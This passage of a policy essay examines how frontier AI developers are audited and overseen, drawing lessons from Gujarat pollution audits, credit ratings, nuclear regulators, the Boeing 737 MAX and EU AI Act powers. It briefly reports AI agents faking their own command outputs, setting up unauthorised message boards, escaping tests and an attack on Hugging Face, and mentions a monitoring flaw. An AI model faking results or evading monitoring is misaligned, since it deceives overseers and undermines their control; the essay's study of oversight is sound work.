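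The Journal published a longer account later that month, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. According to this account, OpenAI suspected the three had leaked details of its model designs to Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

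Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had OpenAI's permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with him. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove this access nearly a year earlier, had opened one sensitive message by mistake and had reported it immediately.

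The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being a source of leaks to the press. Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI fired them for their work on safety. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that the firings had discouraged open discussion of safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

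OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said the company had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that they were committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their full statement. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI didn't say whether it had told the three what the further breach was.

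The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company is entitled to fire people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing those secrets. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back, but it went ahead with METR five weeks later. However, its employees still don't know exactly what the three did wrong, so they can't be sure what they are allowed to tell an evaluator. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

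The rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI is a serious obstacle for such an employee, because OpenAI would learn who wanted to talk. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Korbak wants clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors. These would also help OpenAI, because a company can enforce a written rule more fairly than an unwritten one.

### Verdicts and evidence

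Some critics of these arrangements want an independent evaluator to rule on whether a developer is safe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, thinks evaluators should concentrate on publishing evidence instead. She was writing in a personal capacity.

She argues that AI evaluators have no equivalent of the settled rules accountants use to check a company's books. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and the companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks outsiders should investigate the important questions as scientists would, and publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

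Cotra expects three benefits. Competitors could learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who would gain much less from faster development, could help set its standards. And readers could tell which evaluators do good work, so a developer would gain less from inviting a friendly one.

The Hugging Face report supports her on the last point. METR's automated search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the output of their own commands. METR also disclosed that the search had missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, so a careful reader can tell that 7% is probably too low. If METR had written only that such tampering was limited, nobody outside could have noticed the problem. Cotra concedes that METR didn't release its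 code or its instructions to the AI agents.

Evidence alone may not be enough for someone who has to decide this week whether a training run should continue. Most people also can't interpret a thousand transcripts, so they will rely on somebody's verdict. An evaluator can publish both the evidence and a verdict, so these objections don't defeat Cotra's argument, but somebody still has to reach that verdict while the scientists disagree. Her argument is also weaker for simple factual questions, such as whether a company kept the logs it promised to keep, where a trustworthy evaluator's yes or no is enough.

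Developers have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could carry what they learn at one to the other, even unintentionally. The companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators as they work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also prevent an individual evaluator from directly comparing two developers' safeguards. Some evidence is also dangerous to publish. If METR and Redwood had published the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring before the company fixed it, they would have shown attackers how to exploit it. In such cases, delaying publication until the flaw is fixed protects the company just as well as permanent secrecy does.

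The hardest cases are those where the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Before OpenAI fired them, Balesni and his colleagues had been warning about new model designs that would let AI systems reason at length without writing much of it down, which would make them harder to monitor. An evaluator would want to know whether a developer was building such a model. But model architecture is one of the few subjects Anthropic keeps from METR, and OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak about its own designs when it fired the three. An evaluator can partly get around this by measuring how much reasoning a finished model writes down, but that doesn't show what the developer plans to build next.

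More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against company retaliation, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Developers could meet most of these demands without publishing their architectures.

### The decisions that embedding moves

A slowdown rule involves six decisions, and embedding outside evaluators in a company gives them partial control over two: measuring capabilities and disclosing evidence. At Anthropic, METR can choose its own methods and publish what it finds, except for a few categories of secrets. At OpenAI, evaluators have similar freedom, but only within a much smaller area that the company has agreed to. Both companies still run most of their own tests and choose their evaluators.

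The developer keeps the other four: it writes the trigger, can amend it, makes the official finding even if its evaluators disagree, and decides what happens next. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't choose its regulator, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

An evaluator can still influence those decisions, since a developer will find it harder to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when METR has published evidence of it. This pressure works best when the evidence comes out early. If evaluators had already been embedded at OpenAI in May 2026, with access to its monitoring records, they might have noticed the unauthorised message boards two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They could have warned OpenAI and perhaps the public, but only OpenAI could have stopped the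 training.

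## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who work inside them. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and lawmakers in California, Connecticut and Washington have also turned to private assessors. Under most of these measures, the developer picks and pays the assessor. The best direct evidence about that arrangement comes from factories in western India.

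### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat created a system of environmental audits for the state's dirtier factories. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so it required auditors to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and it barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

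These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to both plants and auditors, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A separate 2013 report on the same research, under nearly the same title, puts the cost of a proper audit at 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so the cheapest auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing businesses and moved into consulting, because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

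The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the measurements and a small profit.
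3. They had independent technical staff repeat a random 20% of the auditors' visits, unannounced.
4. In the second year, they paid the most accurate third of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. For soot and other particles, auditors in the old system placed 73% of readings just under the limit, while the technical staff found only 19% in that range. In the new system the figures were 39% and 14%, so some false reporting continued. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired them.

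The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. One measure of organic waste in water fell by about half.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the pay changes and the repeat visits together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They raised the money for the central pool themselves. They recommended charging the plants in future, but didn't test whether plants would pay or would lobby to shrink the fund.

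In a separate part of the research, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections at half the plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. According to their preliminary analysis, the pollution board sent these plants more citations and warnings but didn't impose significantly more of its expensive penalties, and the plants' pollution didn't fall significantly. Extra inspections seem to do little when companies don't expect expensive penalties to follow.

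### What a second auditor could check

The safeguards that failed in Gujarat look a lot like those in the new AI laws, which emphasise auditors' competence and ban the crudest forms of payment. Gujarat's auditors mostly had the skills to do the job. Their reports improved when someone other than the plant being audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

The checking is the hardest part to copy. A technician can return to a chimney a week later and measure the same pollutant, but two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it would deceive its developer, as METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence on Anthropic's acceleration. Paying evaluators according to how closely they agreed would reward each for guessing what the other would write, and would punish one who noticed a danger the other had missed.

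Another team can still repeat parts of an AI audit by rerunning a test, or by confirming that a developer kept its logs and that a repaired safeguard works. A supervisor could also plant a problem and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical example in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier declares the surplus. Doing this in Gujarat would have meant encouraging factories to pollute. With AI, the supervisor could give the auditor a model with a hidden flaw and keep the model inside a secure laboratory. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, but an auditor that misses most of them probably shouldn't certify developers.

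Having so few frontier developers also makes random re-checks and random assignment of auditors less effective. An audit team in Gujarat could cover 15 plants, which meant 45 visits a year. If a supervisor independently repeats 20% of visits, the chance that none of the team's 45 visits is checked is about 1 in 23,000. An AI auditor that does only two audits a year has a 64% chance of not being checked. A supervisor of AI auditors would therefore need to re-check part of every audit, which would probably be feasible because there would be so few. Random assignment is weaker because, if only three organisations can do the work, a developer will soon know all of them.

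Duflo and colleagues suspected that their reforms would matter less for Gujarat's larger plants, whose auditors are mostly engineering colleges and similar institutions that care more about their reputations, but they had no data on those audits. METR resembles an engineering college more than a cut-price pollution auditor, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic supports the comparison. But an auditor's concern for its reputation keeps it accurate only if outsiders can discover its mistakes.

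### When S&P began charging issuers

Credit ratings are closer to AI audits, because both are judgements about something that may never happen. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to default on a bond. For a few years in the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used the ratings. In July 1974, S&P began charging issuers as well.

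*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until there was no difference. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the economy can't easily explain the rise.

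S&P's ratings rose by an average of a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That cut the interest issuers paid by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year for the typical issue in 1974. In their published 2012 article, Jiang and colleagues found the rise only among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain.

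Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same switch and reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. On that reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. The switch could have made ratings both more informative and more lenient, perhaps because a paying client shares more information and also expects to be treated well. AI developers could likewise open more of their records to an auditor they had chosen than to one they resented. The credit-rating evidence is therefore more mixed than the evidence from Gujarat, where the researchers had independent measurements of the pollution.

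### Where the money could come from

If the developer pays the auditor, a law can forbid it from paying more for a favourable report, but the auditor will still want its contract renewed. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from an audit and hopes to keep the client for five more years. If an unfavourable report makes the client 30 percentage points more likely to leave, writing one costs the auditor $3 million in expected profit, more than it earned from the audit. If the auditor also makes $4 million a year in profit from consulting for the developer, the cost rises to $9 million. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would remove most of this pressure until the last year or so.

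Consulting ties can also affect organisations that aren't mainly after money. SaferAI, for example, helped G42 write its safety policy and later scored that policy against those of G42's competitors. It may have scored them all fairly, but it had an interest in the result because it had helped write one of them. Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers fix problems during training, and would have the same conflict of interest if it later audited the finished model.

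Under a levy, developers would pay for audits without choosing the auditors. They would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and set their fees. Setting the levy as a share of revenue would avoid the extra burden that fixed audit costs place on smaller developers, but it would also give the fund a small stake in the industry's growth, because a finding that stopped a lucrative product would reduce the next year's levy. Setting the fund's budget several years ahead would reduce that stake.

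The public body might also choose badly, for example by sending an expert on biological weapons to examine a developer's computer security, or by picking an auditor with close links to a rival. It would be reasonable to let developers object to a particular auditor for stated reasons, as long as they couldn't keep objecting until they got the one they wanted.

An evaluator funded by donations, such as METR, has no fee to lose, although METR still needs free access to developers' models. But a donor who had become rich from a developer's shares would have a stake in the evaluator's findings. If a law required an annual audit of every large developer, donors would also be paying a routine business cost for some of the richest companies in the world.

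The state could instead use its own inspectors, paid from taxes. If the law gave them a right of entry, they wouldn't need the developer's business or goodwill. But developers can offer skilled inspectors far more than a civil-service salary, and a government that wants its national companies to win the race can cut the inspectorate's budget. Even keeping a list of private auditors costs money. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency that would have run an early version of California's enrolment scheme for AI auditors expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

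Of these options, a levy with assigned auditors is closest to what worked in Gujarat. A government could adopt part of it without creating a fund, by choosing each developer's auditor and fixing the fee but still having the developer pay. Duflo and colleagues recommended something similar for Gujarat, and noted that the pollution board could randomly assign auditors using Microsoft Excel.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

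Many recent proposals would give auditing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses to certify developers against safety standards. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea partly to Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between developers. In her "regulatory markets", a government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, has proposed a version called private governance, and the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

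The case for these bodies is that legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that any detailed legislation will soon be out of date. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition improves a product in the ways its buyers care about, and a developer may care more about getting a certificate quickly than about a thorough inspection. In Gujarat's highly competitive audit market, auditors competed by charging less than an honest audit cost.

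Hadfield's answer is for the government to hold verifiers accountable for outcomes, with the power to take away their licences. That should work for frequent harms. If one verifier's clients leak customers' data ten times as often as another's, the regulator will notice within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for this to work. Suppose the clients of a lax verifier have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 0.1% chance. After five years, the lax verifier has a 95% chance of a record without a disaster, compared with 99.5% for the strict one. The regulator would have to judge the verifiers by how they worked, which requires much of the expertise it was supposed not to need.

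### Making insurers bear the loss

AI Frontiers would replace the hired verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has to estimate how dangerous a developer is to set a premium, and it loses money if the estimate is too low. It could hire its own inspectors and charge less to developers that adopted better safeguards. The developer would still choose its insurer and would want a cheap one. But unlike a verifier paid a flat fee, an insurer that underpriced the risk to win business would risk its own capital.

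An insurer's incentive to reduce risk mostly disappears when a disaster would do far more harm than the policy covers. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 billion and, as in the earlier stopping-point example, a catastrophe would do $10,000 billion of harm. At a risk of 1% a year, the insurer expects to pay $50 million a year and the public expects to lose $100 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $25 million a year and the public $50 billion. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it, even though the public would save 500 times that amount.

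An insurer also has no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If the annual risk is 1%, it has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, so managers who set the premium too low could collect their bonuses and leave before a claim is made. A cautious insurer may refuse the business. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and others, urges governments to settle requests from insurers about excluding AI risks, so some insurers seem to want less of this business. If cover were compulsory and no insurer would sell it, a developer would have to stop work because of the insurance industry's commercial decision.

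Insurance looks most useful for accidents an insurer can afford to cover, such as an AI agent damaging a customer's systems. Insurers could pay for much of the routine inspection aimed at preventing these accidents. For the harms that slowdown rules mainly address, the judge needs to be someone who loses something when the public does, or who at least gains nothing by being lenient.

### An auditor for the auditors

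*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest design for a private auditing profession. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They would check the company's claims and judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse automatically when those assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

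They grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. At the lowest of four levels, the best that current practice achieves, the auditor depends heavily on what the company tells it. At the next level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more private information and takes less on trust. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do audits at the top two levels. These grades would discourage a developer from calling a week of tests on a finished model an "independent audit" without further explanation.

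To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

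A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created by law in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. After the 2002 reform, listed companies still paid their auditors. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the American securities regulator wanted Congress to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. As of 2013, the researchers knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

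A supervisor of this kind could do for AI what the repeat visits did in Gujarat, especially if it re-examined part of every audit. It would be less effective if it checked only paperwork and credentials, since Gujarat's pollution board had already tried that.

The proposal comes largely from people with a stake in it. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could do such audits, and two people from the AI Underwriting Company. The paper says that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. These people are also among those who know most about testing AI models, and their call for a body that could put a bad auditor out of business doesn't obviously serve their interests. An established auditor might still benefit if accreditation kept out newcomers.

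### What the new laws require

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the state AI laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No company has to comply before 1 January 2028, and each gets at least 90 days to prepare once it counts as a large frontier developer. Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer qualifies if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue.

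In that version, the developer retains the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Senate's definitions don't define that term, so a court or regulator may have to decide whether a large consulting contract counts. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff, and it sees the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The bill still required the annual audit when the legislature passed it on 29 May 2026, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

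California's bill on verification organisations, SB 813, became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers writes that the bill failed, but only its legal shield did. An earlier version would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified, leaving an injured person to prove otherwise. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

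SB 813 requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how to designate verifiers and when to suspend them, including for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require anyone to hire one. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a reasonable market rate that doesn't depend on the result, and they must report changes in their funding every year. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

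The table also includes Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in the spring, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. The entries for both are based on AI Frontiers' account, and the entry on payment in Illinois is based on the Senate version of that state's bill.

| Measure | Must a developer hire an assessor? | Who chooses | Who pays |
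|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, but not by result |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay, but not by result |
| Connecticut's pilot | A certificate helps a company in court | Typically the developer, from up to five approved organisations | Typically the developer |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, for the largest developers | Typically the developer, from licensed organisations | Typically the developer |

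None of the four adopts the combination that worked in Gujarat. They would probably stop a developer from hiring an unqualified friend or paying a bonus for a clean report, but they wouldn't stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a milder one the following year. Illinois could fix this fairly cheaply by drawing each developer's auditor from a list and setting the fee. A federal law could displace the Illinois audit. The Senate's version lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard, provided that the standard requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If Congress copied the Illinois rules on choosing and paying auditors, developers could still replace strict auditors with milder ones.

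The Illinois audit would still be narrow under better rules for choosing and paying auditors. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it, and on whether the developer's internal controls are adequate. The developer sets the thresholds in that framework. If one threshold were as lax as xAI's limit on lying, even an auditor chosen by lot and paid from a levy would have to report that a model just within that threshold had passed.

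## What separating builder from watchdog requires

Even an honest auditor can't tighten a lax threshold or order a developer to stop. If developers are to lose control of those decisions, a public body must make them instead, and it must not depend on developers for its appointments, money, information or authority. Governments have tried to create this kind of separation in nuclear power and aviation. Official inquiries into three cases describe what went wrong before the reforms and what the reforms left unchanged.

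### The Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both building up a civilian nuclear industry and licensing its reactors. The AEC put its licensing staff in a separate branch in 1961, but the people developing new reactors still controlled the money for safety research. They cared most about a future design, the breeder reactor, so the licensing staff had to judge the emergency cooling of ordinary reactors with fewer experiments than they wanted. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, scientists from government laboratories revealed doubts the AEC had played down about the emergency cooling.

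The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its promotional work to an energy research agency and its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office. The NRC's five commissioners serve fixed terms, and under the Act the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act also required company directors to report serious defects, and in 1978 Congress added protection for nuclear workers who raise concerns.

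In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors to shut because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny investigated and found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's licensing staff. It also found that the NRC concentrated on licensing new plants and learned too little from those already running. The same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had clearly warned other operators.

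The split gave the regulator its own research and leadership, but the staff's habits took longer to change. Commissioners' statutory protection against removal has also proved weaker than it looks. In 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving any of the permitted reasons.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials rotated between the two, so an inspector's next job might be to promote the industry he had just inspected. Yet Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty that requires an "effective separation" between regulating nuclear power and promoting it.

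In 2012, the Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission reported that the regulators and TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its electricity. The regulators didn't make TEPCO fix this. They had earlier decided that operators didn't need to plan for a long power failure, then asked the operators to write the justification. The tsunami of March 2011 cut the power, and three reactors melted down. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

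A 2012 law created Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry and required parliament to approve its commissioners. Its staff may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power, although the law allowed exceptions for the first five years. The authority later absorbed a technical agency to gain more experts. It applied new safety standards to existing plants, so every reactor had to meet them before restarting, and none operated between September 2013 and August 2015. In 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, because of a possible active fault under the Tsuruga 2 reactor.

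But most of the new authority's original staff came from the old agency, and in 2022 it emerged that some of them had held undisclosed meetings with economy ministry officials about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The commissioners approved the change four to one in 2023. Parliament then moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the safety law to one that the economy ministry administers. The authority still inspects old reactors, but because parliament could amend the law, the ministry that promotes nuclear power regained some control over how long they can run.

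### Boeing's authorised representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was legally separate from the aircraft industry, and in 1996 Congress removed most of the language about promoting aviation from its mandate. But the FAA didn't have enough staff to examine every part of every aircraft, so it let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees and they reported to it, but a 2005 rule allowed companies to choose and manage them. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office supervising them had about 45.

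Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus when it designed the 737 MAX. It had promised one customer, Southwest Airlines, a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a strong reason to present the plane as very similar to older 737s. During development, Boeing made its new MCAS software about four times as powerful. MCAS could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about the increase in power when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

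In its 2020 report on the plane, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that some of Boeing's authorised representatives had known about safety problems and hadn't told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

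A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Five weeks later, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had already sent pilots new instructions, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only a year later. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. China grounded the plane the next day and Europe the day after, both before the FAA did.

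A 2020 law let the FAA approve or reject Boeing's choice of representatives, made it illegal for managers to interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. But Boeing still employs the representatives, and in 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that the company could retaliate against them, particularly through their pay and layoff ranking.

The FAA did learn to use its own authority. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, it capped MAX production at 38 planes a month and didn't raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. This is an example of a public authority setting the pace, since Boeing could keep building planes but couldn't speed up until the FAA was satisfied with its quality control.

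### Eight conditions

The three cases suggest what an authority would need before it could take over decisions from AI developers.

| Condition | Why it matters | Decisions it protects most |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal outside the developer's control | Boeing managed the people who judged its planes for the FAA | Making the finding, choosing the consequence |
| Secure funding | The AEC's promoters controlled the safety research budget | Measuring |
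| A right to information | FAA officials didn't know how powerful MCAS had become | Measuring, disclosing the evidence |
| In-house expertise | Japan's regulators asked operators to supply the reasoning | Writing the trigger, making the finding |
| Power to order and end a halt | INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but only the NRC could close it | Choosing the consequence |
| Protection for staff who report | Boeing's representatives feared the consequences of speaking up | Measuring, disclosing the evidence |
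| Limits on job-switching | Japanese officials moved between regulating and promoting | Making the finding, amending the rule |
| Appeal | Regulators make mistakes, and a halt can cost a company a lot | Making the finding, choosing the consequence |

None of the three disasters resulted from a missing right of appeal. A right of appeal is meant to protect developers, and it also makes a strong power to halt their work easier for them to accept.

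A watchdog can have secure funding without relying on taxes. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, and a company that dislikes the NRC's decisions can't stop paying. Congress must still approve the NRC's budget every year, so its funding is more exposed to pressure from politicians than from the industry.

The FAA met several of these conditions on paper in 2018. It had the power to ground the MAX, and its analysts had produced an alarming estimate. But it did not have to publish the estimate or explain why it was letting the planes fly. An authority over AI should have to do both, since otherwise it could keep a finding secret as easily as a developer can.

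### What public authorities can do now

The European Commission probably has stronger powers over frontier models than any other Western government body. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to investigate their developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Its AI Office can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so (European Commission, *Article 92*).

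On paper, the European Commission can demand more access than METR or Apollo has negotiated. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may ask for a model's weights and source code, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would track what the testers do. A developer can object to an expert who isn't independent, but can't choose a replacement. The Commission must also consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. That is a sensible precaution, although it could count against the evaluators who know the developers best.

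Before August, the Commission had to rely on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in the spring that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the Mythos model without getting access, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A developer with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's maximum for repeated violations but still much less than the $30 billion that stopping alone costs the developer in the stopping-point example.

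It is much less clear whether the European Commission can stop a training run. *Article 93* lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, all of which concern the model's availability on the market. It can also ask for "mitigation measures" if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. In an emergency, its procedural rules allow interim orders, "including" keeping a model off the market. A lawyer could argue that either power extends to a pause in training, because neither explicitly rules one out.

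Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) reports the Commission's view that developers' duties begin with a model's large pre-training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar Soares interviewed, calls the AI Act "product legislation", built around placing things on the market, and says there is no consensus on how its powers apply to models still in testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from tests. The models behind the Hugging Face attack caused damage before there was a product on the market for any European regulator to recall.

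So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Soares writes that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May. A right to information therefore depends partly on the developer recognising that it has something to report.

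The Commission also resembles the old AEC, because it promotes the industry it regulates. At a meeting in November, the AI Office gave updates on both its enforcement and its innovation work. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU as keen to catch up in AI, where it is a distant third. Europe has few frontier developers, so it has less to lose from a halt than America does, but that could change if its industrial policy succeeds.

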